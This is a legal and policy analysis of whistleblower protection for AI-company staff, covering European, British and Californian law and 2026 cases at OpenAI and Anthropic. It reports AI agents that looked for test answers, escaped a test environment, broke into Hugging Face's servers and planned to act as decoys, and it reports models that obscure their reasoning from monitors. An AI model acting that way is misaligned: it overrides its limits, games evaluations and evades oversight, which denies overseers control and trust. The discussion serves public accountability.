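Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to employees who reveal confidential information. The court hears complaints against states, not companies. An employee must normally sue in national courts first and then argue that those courts failed to protect their rights. The United States is not a party to the convention, so a Californian employee dismissed by a Californian company cannot rely on it.

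Iacob Guja was head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. In 2003 he gave a newspaper two letters suggesting that politicians were pressuring prosecutors. One was from the deputy speaker of parliament about a case against four police officers. The office dismissed him. In 2008 the court's Grand Chamber, its highest formation, unanimously found that Moldova had violated his freedom of expression and set out six criteria for such cases.

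The court said that an employee owes the employer loyalty and discretion, and should first go to a superior or another competent body if practicable. Guja had no such option because the Prosecutor General had known about the deputy speaker's letter for about six months and had shown no sign of acting on it, and Moldovan law offered no procedure for reporting. The letters were genuine, Guja had no improper motive, and dismissal was the heaviest penalty available. The disclosure harmed confidence in the prosecutor's office, but the court gave more weight to the public's interest in learning about political interference. Moldova reinstated Guja after the judgment but dismissed him again within days, and in 2018 the court found a second violation.

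### Halet v. Luxembourg and disclosures of legal conduct

Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). In 2012, after a television program had exposed the favorable tax deals that Luxembourg gave multinational companies, he gave the program's journalist 16 more documents, mostly corporate tax returns. The deals were legal. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court convicted him and fined him €1,000. A chamber of the European court upheld the conviction in 2021, but the Grand Chamber overruled the chamber in February 2023 by twelve votes to five.

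| Criterion | What the court asks | Finding in *Halet* |
|---|---|---|
| Other channels | Could the person have raised the matter effectively with a superior or an authority? | No, because the practices were legal and part of PwC's normal business |
| Public interest | Does the public have a legitimate interest in the information? | Yes, the documents contributed to a debate about corporate taxation |
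| Authenticity | Is the information accurate, and did the person check it as far as possible? | Yes, the documents were genuine |
| Harm to the employer | How much damage did the disclosure do? | Some harm to PwC's reputation, but no proven lasting damage |
| Good faith | Did the person act for profit or out of a grudge? | No |
| Severity of the penalty | How harsh was the penalty, and would it deter others? | Too harsh, since he had a criminal conviction after already losing his job |

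The Luxembourg appeal court had accepted much of this. It convicted Halet because it thought the documents had revealed nothing essential or new, and that the harm to PwC therefore outweighed their value. The Grand Chamber held that information can still be of public interest when a debate is already under way, and that the appeal court had interpreted this interest too narrowly. In addition to the harm to PwC, the Grand Chamber considered harm to PwC's clients and to professional secrecy, but still found that the public interest was greater.

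The judgment's definition of the public interest matters most for AI workers. The court recognized a public interest in disclosures about unlawful conduct, legal but reprehensible conduct, and matters that cause debate over whether they harm the public. The case for disclosure is strongest for unlawful conduct and weakest for matters of debate. A decision to release a model that staff think is dangerous could qualify even if no law forbade it, although the Whistleblower Directive would not normally cover that decision.

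Four of the dissenting judges wrote a joint opinion, and Judge Kjølbro wrote his own. Broadly, they objected that Luxembourg's courts had already applied the six criteria carefully and that an international court should not reweigh them without strong reasons. The four judges also worried that the debate category was too vague. Almost any confidential document about a large company could cause a debate, so neither the employee nor the employer can easily predict what a court will protect. This is a serious problem in AI, where experts disagree about whether ordinary work on more capable models itself endangers the public. The other five criteria limit this problem somewhat, because an employee with a weak public interest argument still has to justify the harm from the disclosure.

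The authenticity criterion is a further limit. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a doctor found electronic records that seemed to show a colleague practicing euthanasia and went to the authorities. The paper files, which he had not consulted, would have shown that the patients had received proper palliative care. The court accepted that he had acted in good faith but upheld his dismissal because he had not checked such a grave accusation carefully enough. An AI company employee who reports a single alarming log without checking easily available records of the same test could lose for the same reason.

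If the Dublin employee told a newspaper about the escaped model before contacting any authority, she would struggle to meet the first criterion, because the AI Office has a channel for such reports. Her case would be much stronger if the office had ignored her report, or if the company was about to run a more capable model behind the same defenses. In either case, she could reduce the harm by describing the break-in without explaining how the model did it.

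The court's protection also comes late. Guja waited almost five years from his dismissal to the judgment, and Halet waited more than ten from his disclosure. The six criteria are mainly useful to a current employee because national courts are supposed to apply them too.

### British law

The United Kingdom has left the EU, so neither the directive nor the AI Act protects workers there, but the country is still bound by the human rights convention. Its Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. UK law matters to AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

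British law does not require a breach. A worker can report information if they reasonably believe that it shows that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered" and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The law has no equivalent of California's threshold of 50 people. A tribunal has interpreted "likely" in this part of the law as more probable than not. This standard applies to the danger rather than the harm, so a small chance of a catastrophe may meet it even if people will probably never be hurt.

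The conditions become stricter as the disclosure moves further from the employer. Telling the employer or a lawyer is easiest. A worker can also go to a "prescribed person", an official body on a government list, if they reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject falls within that body's remit. For AI, the most relevant ones are

- the Information Commissioner, for data protection;
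- Ofcom, the communications regulator, for online safety;
- the Competition and Markets Authority, for consumer protection;
- the Health and Safety Executive, for dangers arising from work activities; and
- members of the House of Commons, for any subject on the list.

None of these bodies has a general remit over frontier models. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests them and would probably understand a report best, does not appear to be on the list. A DeepMind researcher who went directly to the institute would therefore have to meet the same conditions as one who went to the press. The researcher must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. Normally, the researcher must also have raised the matter with the employer or a prescribed person first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes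 some of these conditions for an "exceptionally serious" failure.

Any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void. Compensation for dismissal has no upper limit, which matters for people with large equity awards. A dismissed worker who applies within seven days can also ask a tribunal to keep their contract in force until the case is decided. A bad motive doesn't remove protection, but the tribunal can reduce the compensation by up to a quarter. Adding the AI Security Institute to the list of prescribed persons would be a simple improvement, since the government could do it by order without a new act.

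## Two warnings of September 2026 about OpenAI's Astra and from inside Anthropic

On September 1, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) that OpenAI had built its next model, Astra, with a technique that hid part of the model's reasoning. A week later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Both warnings went straight to the public, and American law barely protects employees who disclose concerns that way. The Astra leak revealed a technical fact, which OpenAI could confirm, deny or explain, while Coxon revealed little or nothing confidential and mostly shared his conclusions.

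### Why overseers read a model's reasoning

Before answering a hard question, most advanced models write out their intermediate steps in a text called a chain of thought. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) explains that the model uses this text as a scratchpad, and people can follow it because it is in English. Overseers can search it, often using another AI system, for misbehavior that isn't visible in the final answer. For example, if a model passes a programming test, its chain of thought may show whether it solved the problem or found the answer key.

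These notes were useful after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who noted that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, took part in that investigation. According to a letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), the models had discussed getting caught and had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. Server logs, which record what a program did, would rarely reveal a plan like that.

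### What The Information reported

The technique is recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. A language model has a stack of layers, each of which performs a calculation on the text so far. An ordinary model runs the text through the stack once before it writes the next word or part of a word. A model with recurrent depth runs the text through some of the layers several times. If a model has 100 layers and runs 40 of them three times, it performs 180 layers' worth of calculation before each word or part of a word, instead of 100.

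Looped models are attractive because they could cost less. Kahn cites studies in which they matched ordinary models with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. The drawback is that the extra calculation happens in numbers that people can't read, so the model may reach the same answer with fewer written steps.

OpenAI had limited its use of the method to keep the chain of thought readable, according to a summary of the report in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI’s upcoming Astra model uses a looping technique* (2026). Researchers inside and outside the company worried that competitors would not accept the same limit. Several safety experts told Kahn that this precedent alarmed them more than Astra did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". The red line was an informal norm,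 and no law appears to forbid the method.

### What OpenAI acknowledged

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm, but they confirmed the central fact by saying that OpenAI had limited how far it used the looped design. Pachocki promised to share more about the design later. He expected monitoring to get harder even without such changes. One reason, Tech Brew reports, is that models are getting better at manipulating how they put their thoughts into words.

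OpenAI released Astra on September 3. In the system card, a document about the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI (2026) reported that Astra was less "monitorable" than earlier models, meaning that its chain of thought contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that the company said Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional. OpenAI admitted that it used the technique and that Astra was harder to monitor, but disputed that the technique was the cause.

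The independent AI researcher Sebastian Raschka partly supports OpenAI on this point. He explains that looping does not by itself suppress written reasoning, because it adds hidden calculation just as ordinary layers do. An ordinary model with 180 layers would do as much hidden calculation before each word as the looped one in the example above. Raschka suggests that the reporter may have misunderstood the method. But he also says that a model that loops more may need to write fewer steps. The technique could therefore still have contributed to the drop, though outsiders can't tell how much.

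Even official figures can be misleading. OpenAI later revised the system card to stress that its measure of "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how it is being graded or monitored, counts only reasoning that the model writes down. A model that writes less could get a better score without behaving better. An employee who leaked only that score might have given a false impression in good faith.

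### Senator Blumenthal's questions

On September 9 Blumenthal sent Sam Altman seven questions and asked for answers by September 24. Two were about Astra. He asked how OpenAI had assessed the effect of recurrent depth on oversight and record-keeping, and why it had released, only weeks after the Hugging Face incident, a model it knew was better at evading monitoring.

The other five were mostly about the incident. On an abandoned German website, outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and Blumenthal asked how the company had failed to notice the posts. He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, and when it had told its board's safety committee about the breaches.

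It is unclear how much the leak contributed to this letter. The Information was the first to report that Astra used recurrent depth, but for the Astra passages Blumenthal cited public posts that Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood had written under their own names. Those posts gave him most of what he needed.

Blumenthal based one of his best questions on a much smaller disclosure, an unnamed OpenAI employee's remark to Time that related incidents had been "happening for a while" internally. The remark contained no technical detail, but it was enough for him to ask for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. By September 17, OpenAI had announced six more instances of "concerning or unexpected" behavior, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). The company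 may have planned to do so anyway. Its answers to Blumenthal do not appear to be public.

### The objection from safety researchers

Some of the people most worried about unreadable reasoning thought the leak made things worse. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni write that the article undermined their work on limits that several AI companies would observe together. Balesni had been working with people at other organizations on commitments to keep models monitorable. OpenAI had dismissed all three in October, and they deny being the source of the leak.

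They don't explain in their letter how the article did this damage, but there are plausible ways. A company will forgo a cheaper design only if it expects its competitors to do the same. A report that OpenAI already uses the design suggests that the limit has failed before anyone has signed it, and that the savings are worth having in a top model. Leaks also make managers less willing to let staff share drafts with outsiders, which negotiations of this kind depend on.

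Publicity can also help companies reach an agreement. After the report appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo publicly urged Pachocki to lead the work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Korbak and colleagues quote Pachocki as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorable architectures". Companies may find it easier to abandon private talks than public promises. Still, Balesni was much closer to the negotiations than any outside commentator, so his account deserves some weight.

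OpenAI also had a better claim to confidentiality than Microsoft had against Shane Jones. Researchers had already published work on looped models, but competitors could learn something useful from knowing that OpenAI had made one work at this scale. The public mainly needed to know that Astra was harder to monitor, and OpenAI published that two days after the leak. The leak therefore gave the public only the design itself and slightly earlier notice.

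### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He worked first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on September 8 in a series of posts that drew more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

His most quoted claim was that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is over. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that could improve itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's understood it well but felt "locked in a race to get there first".

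The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He did not say that either company's safety work was fake.

The day after the posts, Coxon gave an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said that models now routinely recognize when people are testing them, and pointed to the summer's break-ins, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced.

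Coxon's warning was a forecast from someone who knew the work well. None of the widely quoted posts contains a test result, a document or an unreported incident. A broadly worded confidentiality agreement might cover what colleagues say at work about danger, but Anthropic's leaders had said similar things in public for years. The company had also promised in 2024 not to use non-disparagement terms against people who raised safety concerns.

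He left two months before his first Anthropic equity would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss the posts as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value. He still owned equity in OpenAI.

### Agreement inside Anthropic

Two senior employees backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees were more concerned the more senior they were.

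These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what AI developers *believe*. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, also supports it. The typical machine learning researcher surveyed gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, or 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

They are much weaker evidence that the danger is that large. Colleagues who read the same papers and talk every day are not independent witnesses, and people who already fear AI may be more likely to join a company known for worrying about it. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

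Outsiders can learn more from another of Hubinger's statements than from his probability. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He was describing his own field, shortly before the company hoped to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could respond by publishing a plan.

Anthropic did not issue a corporate response at first. On September 12 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that slowing down by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). He later told CNN that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed on.

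### Congress and the critics

Lawmakers who rarely engaged with AI policy responded to Coxon, and the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from the two companies' staff, according to Reuters in *‘AI could kill all humans’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Their proposals had little in common. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a special committee. House Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent.

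Senator Ted Cruz also mentioned a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", so Coxon did not prompt it.

Blumenthal's letter came a day after Coxon's posts and doesn't mention them. In it, he asks one company for particular records by a particular date. Coxon's warning got far more attention, but it gave lawmakers nothing as specific to act on, and each of them could use it to support a policy they already favored.

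Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, attacked this style of warning in an October 5 letter to Amodei. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno cited Coxon and Hubinger and asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings in a product that it said might kill them. He also complained that such warnings don't explain how AI could help defend against the dangers they describe.

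Moreno's second complaint is fair. Fortune's AI reporter similarly complained that Coxon's posts left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. But the point about investors is an argument for telling them more. If Anthropic's leaders believe the risk is real, investors are better off hearing about it before they buy, and securities law requires a prospectus to describe such risks.

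### What a reader could verify

| Claim | What outsiders could check | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | OpenAI's staff confirmed limited use | How many times the model loops |
| Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models | OpenAI published test results | Most of the underlying records |
| Recurrent depth caused the drop | Experts could debate how the method works | A comparison with the same model without looping |
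| AI developers believe AI could kill everyone | Colleagues' statements and surveys | What the silent majority of staff think |
| AI could kill everyone by 2030 | The arguments for and against | No document could settle it in advance |
| Staff no longer check AI-written code carefully | Very little | The companies' code review records |

Coxon testified to the New York City Council on October 5 that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff don't check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). This was more useful than anything in his posts. An investigator could follow it up with questions that a company could answer without revealing how to build a model, such as how much AI-written code it had put into use without a person reading it, and how often reviewers had rejected changes.

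### Whether secrecy encourages general alarm

Confidentiality rules encourage this. Someone who leaves an AI company today can usually call it reckless without much legal risk, but may face a lawsuit for publishing the test that led them to that view. An employee with alarming evidence may therefore post the same words as one with only a bad feeling, and readers have no good way to tell them apart. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) says he resigned from OpenAI partly to speak more freely, though he still had to keep its secrets.

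Coxon is not a clear example of this effect, however. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he does not seem to have been hinting at a secret he couldn't reveal. His main objection was to the race between companies, which would have remained a judgment even if he had published every internal document he had.

General warnings also get more attention than detailed ones. Anyone can understand a claim that AI may kill everyone, but readers needed several paragraphs about layers to see why the Astra report mattered, and experts then disagreed about whether the reporter had understood the subject. An employee who wants attention therefore has a reason to leave out the details even when no contract requires it.

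Former employees can be specific without revealing technical secrets. At the same council hearing, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said he had sent its chief executive 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. He said Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. Someone with access to Google's records could check these claims.

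Turner and Kokotajlo testified under subpoena, whereas Coxon came voluntarily. A subpoena can make specific testimony safer, because courts are generally reluctant to let a private contract block evidence that the law compels. Chen (2026) reports in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, also invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". New York's whistleblower law covers disclosures to elected local bodies, so someone employed in that state could have accepted with some protection, normally after telling a supervisor. Coxon's former colleagues in San Francisco would have had a much weaker claim to that protection.

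## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. Less than three months later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the break-in. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni say their jobs required them to talk to people outside the company, and Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident. All three deny leaking the Astra story to the press, so the dispute is mostly about how freely employees may share confidential information with outside safety experts.

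### The Hugging Face incident and METR's role

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it did not name, and had lowered their guardrails for the purpose. In a letter that the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published, 29 members of the House of Representatives summarized what the two companies and the press had disclosed about what happened next:

- The agents looked for the answers to the test instead of solving it.
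- They exploited a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's own infrastructure and moved through its servers until they had an internet connection.
- They then attacked Hugging Face, which might have held the answers.
- They spent more than four days loose on the internet and also targeted a second AI company.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that the agent was its own. It appeared to the members of Congress that OpenAI learned of the intrusion several days after it happened. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its nonprofit mission, says the attack involved more than 17,000 separate actions over a weekend. It also says the agents *regained* access to the internet, which suggests they had had it before.

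OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident. METR released a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An investigator in METR's position needs server logs, the models' written reasoning, and explanations from the engineers who set up the test, almost all of which is confidential. OpenAI had not released the logs when the members of Congress wrote on August 10. Anyone who wanted more than OpenAI's own account had to rely largely on the outside investigators, who relied on OpenAI's staff to answer their questions.

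Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is a little too strong, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI did, and in August the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during the institute's tests. But both organizations knew about these events because their own systems or tests were involved. When a model misbehaves entirely inside OpenAI's network, only OpenAI's staff and the people they tell will know.

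### Korbak's communication with METR

Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI during the investigation. He had also helped look into why Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor.

The Wall Street Journal reported the three dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said at the time that the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Early coverage, such as *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (Washenko, 2026), reported that all three had allegedly shared information with an outside safety group. OpenAI later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It did not give specific reasons or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

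Korbak says OpenAI did make that link in private. He wrote that he was called into a meeting with the head of safety and told the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The reason he was given, only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues add that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". They say he made every effort to follow those policies as they stood.

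OpenAI's public statements and Korbak's account don't strictly contradict each other. If he is right about what he heard, the company objected to *how* he talked to METR, which could mean what he shared, when he shared it, how he sent it, or whom he had failed to ask first. Nobody has publicly identified the message or document at issue, or the written rule it broke. It would also help to know whether METR had already promised to keep the information secret. If it had, a mistake by Korbak would probably have done OpenAI little commercial harm, although he could still have broken a rule about who was allowed to send what.

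### Balesni's redacted documents

Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. At OpenAI he was responsible for the cross-company work on monitorability.

OpenAI has made a general public statement about all three researchers but has not commented publicly on his conduct in particular. According to the letter, he discussed the project with board members and senior executives, understood that senior people supported it, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. On X he wrote that the three had lost their jobs because they put safety ahead of the company's "near-term interests".

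OpenAI had a better claim to confidentiality here than in Korbak's case. It had invited METR to investigate in that case, but an agreement among AI companies has to involve competitors, who could use details about how OpenAI's models reason. Redaction reduces that risk only if the person doing it can tell which details would help a competitor. An executive who supports a project also has not necessarily approved every document shared outside the company.

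The public does not know what Balesni shared or with whom. It is also unclear from the letter whether a manager saw the redacted versions before Balesni sent them. Knowing this would come close to settling the matter, because a manager who had read and approved a document could hardly call sharing it a breach of trust afterward.

The researchers also mention a rumor that someone had shared a "board-level memo." They write that OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond to what they think is a mistaken assumption.

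### Wang's access to an executive's email

Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. She says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, a reason unrelated to outside evaluators.

By her account, the company gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. Her own messages and the executive's appeared together, with nothing showing which inbox each came from. She accidentally clicked on a sensitive message, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove the access.

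OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or disputed any of this, and the executive's name and the subject of the email are not public. But Wang's account is unusually easy to check, because IT requests are dated, email systems can often record which messages a person opened, and the executive should still have her report. If the records match her account, dismissal looks far too harsh for a mistake she reported herself, though OpenAI's talk of a pattern would make more sense if they show it happened repeatedly. OpenAI's directors could check the records quickly without publishing anything.

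### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three published their letter on October 8. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, which is the board committee that oversees safety, and to two of OpenAI's advisory bodies. They made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and should not use the firings as a pretext to back out. Sam Altman had said on September 12 that independent evaluators would get ongoing, "employee-like" access.
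2. It should preserve the monitorability of its most capable models. As long as safety depends on monitoring, no frontier company should go ahead with changes that make monitoring harder.
3. It should keep an open dialogue between its safety researchers and outside ones, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

They did not ask for their jobs back.

OpenAI answered the next day. In a post quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News reported, and that its work required a high degree of trust.

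An employer has decent reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public. It could face a defamation suit, and explaining exactly what someone leaked may mean disclosing it again. But OpenAI could publish the policies it calls clear without discussing anyone's conduct. Outsiders could then judge whether the rules were settled, as the company says, or still being developed, as the researchers say.

OpenAI's denial may also be true without answering the complaint. If it fired Korbak for how he shared information with METR, it can truthfully say that it did not punish him for raising a safety concern, but it still punished him for something he did in the course of safety work.

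Wang told her former colleagues that if they "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups", they could be fired next. There is no public evidence yet on whether OpenAI's staff have become more cautious. Even those who thought the firings were fair would have reason to be, because they don't know what the three did wrong and so can't be sure of avoiding it.

### What permission an employee needs

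OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with organizations that test models before release. Evaluators must keep what they learn about OpenAI's business and technology confidential, including the terms of the contract, and need written approval before they publish. METR's terms for the Hugging Face investigation may have differed.

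A contract like this makes it less risky to share information with an evaluator, but it doesn't specify what an employee may share. OpenAI might have wanted METR to see every log of the break-in but nothing about the design of an unreleased model.

OpenAI's whistleblower policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), does not fill this gap. In it, the company promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith and says it expects them to use the channels it lists. It also says employees have the right to report to government agencies, such as the SEC and the California attorney general. But METR is not a government agency, and answering an investigator's questions is not exactly raising a concern.

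Someone in Korbak's position therefore has to rely on his assignment and on what colleagues normally do. American law gives some weight to both. An employee generally has authority to do what the employer has asked and whatever is reasonably necessary to do it, and if managers knowingly tolerate a practice, that is evidence that they permit it. This would be a reasonable defense if OpenAI sued him for disclosing confidential information. It would not protect him from being fired, because an at-will employer can dismiss an employee without showing that he broke a rule.

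It would not take much to put the permission in writing. Before an investigation starts, the company and the evaluator could agree on a page or two that covers

- which employees may talk to the evaluator,
- what they may share without asking,
- the few subjects that need approval, such as the design of other models or security holes that nobody has fixed yet, and
- who gives that approval, and how quickly.

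Employees could copy their exchanges to a shared record, so the company would know what they had sent without approving each message first. Requiring approval for every message would protect secrets better but harm the investigation, because the company under investigation would choose what the investigator learned. The company should warn employees before dismissing them for conduct that the document didn't clearly forbid.

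OpenAI's best argument for strictness is that it had just suffered a serious security failure. Details of how the agents got out could help someone attack its systems, and warning the employee afterward would not retrieve a misdirected document. That is a good reason for a long list of forbidden subjects, but the company would still need to write the list down and show it to the employees bound by it.

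Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the firings as proof that self-policing is dangerous, unsurprisingly given that his organization helps AI whistleblowers. He seems right on this narrow point, because OpenAI chose the investigator, wrote the rules about talking to the investigator, and decided which employees had broken them.

### Whether a statute would protect talking to an evaluator

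None of the American laws or bills covered so far clearly protects what Korbak says he did. SB 53 would probably treat someone with his job in California as a covered employee, but it protects only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The proposed federal act would also protect internal reports to anyone the worker reasonably believes can investigate the problem. Korbak's lawyer could argue that METR was, in effect, part of OpenAI's investigation, but OpenAI would answer that METR was valuable because it was outside the company.

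Adding evaluators to the list of recipients would solve only part of the problem. Technical contacts mostly send investigators log files, corrected dates, and explanations of how monitoring systems work, rather than reports of danger or lawbreaking. A whistleblower statute might protect the one message in which he wrote that a model was still dangerous, but not the hundred others that allowed METR to check whether he was right. To cover those, a law would have to protect employees who assist a safety investigation that their own company has commissioned. Gitau and colleagues' proposal would not do this, because it protects outside testers but not the employees who talk to them.

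British law comes closer, because the Employment Rights Act 1996 treats a worker's disclosure to an outsider as one made to the employer if the worker followed a procedure the employer had authorized. A Google DeepMind researcher in London could benefit from this if the company had told its staff to take concerns to a named evaluator. The information would still have to be of a kind the law protects, such as evidence of a danger to health or safety. If the company had never authorized a procedure, the researcher would have to rely on custom.

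California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework, and OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as that document. If OpenAI promised in the framework that staff could answer evaluators' questions freely, an employee could report interference with an evaluator as a violation of the act. OpenAI has little incentive to make that promise unless a regulator or a major customer asks for it.

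Until the law changes, an employee who tells an evaluator about a serious danger should probably send the same warning to a supervisor on the same day. The message to the supervisor could be a protected disclosure even though the message to the evaluator is not.

### Two earlier dismissals and the problem of motive

OpenAI had fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over a similar kind of sharing. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had also dismissed his colleague Pavel Izmailov, and that it was unclear what either had leaked. According to Aschenbrenner's later account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes in *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. But he says the company told him that his memo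 to the board about weak security was why it was firing him instead of just warning him.

If his account is accurate, employees rarely get such direct evidence of motive. Mowshowitz had not seen anyone deny it. Under a standard like SB 53's, the remark would show that the memo contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would struggle to prove that it would have fired him anyway, because the remark implies that he would otherwise have received a warning.

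Aschenbrenner might still have lost in court. SB 53 did not exist in 2024, California's general statute covers only reports of lawbreaking, and weak security is not necessarily illegal. The proposed federal act would cover a report of a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. OpenAI may also have had a third motive, since Woo and Palazzolo describe Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous fall. If OpenAI fired him for that alliance, no whistleblower law would help him.

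The senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 had opposed the planned release of AI erotica in ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination, a reason unrelated to confidential information, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". The credibility of OpenAI's account depends partly on whether anyone complained about her before she opposed the launch, but the date of the first complaint isn't public.

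She lost her job within weeks of objecting, which looks suspicious. However, timing is weaker evidence for safety staff than for most employees, because raising objections is a large part of their work. Suppose an employee raises concerns at random, once every *m* days on average, and the company fires them for an unrelated reason. The chance that the dismissal falls within *d* days after a concern is

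1 − e^(−*d*/*m*)

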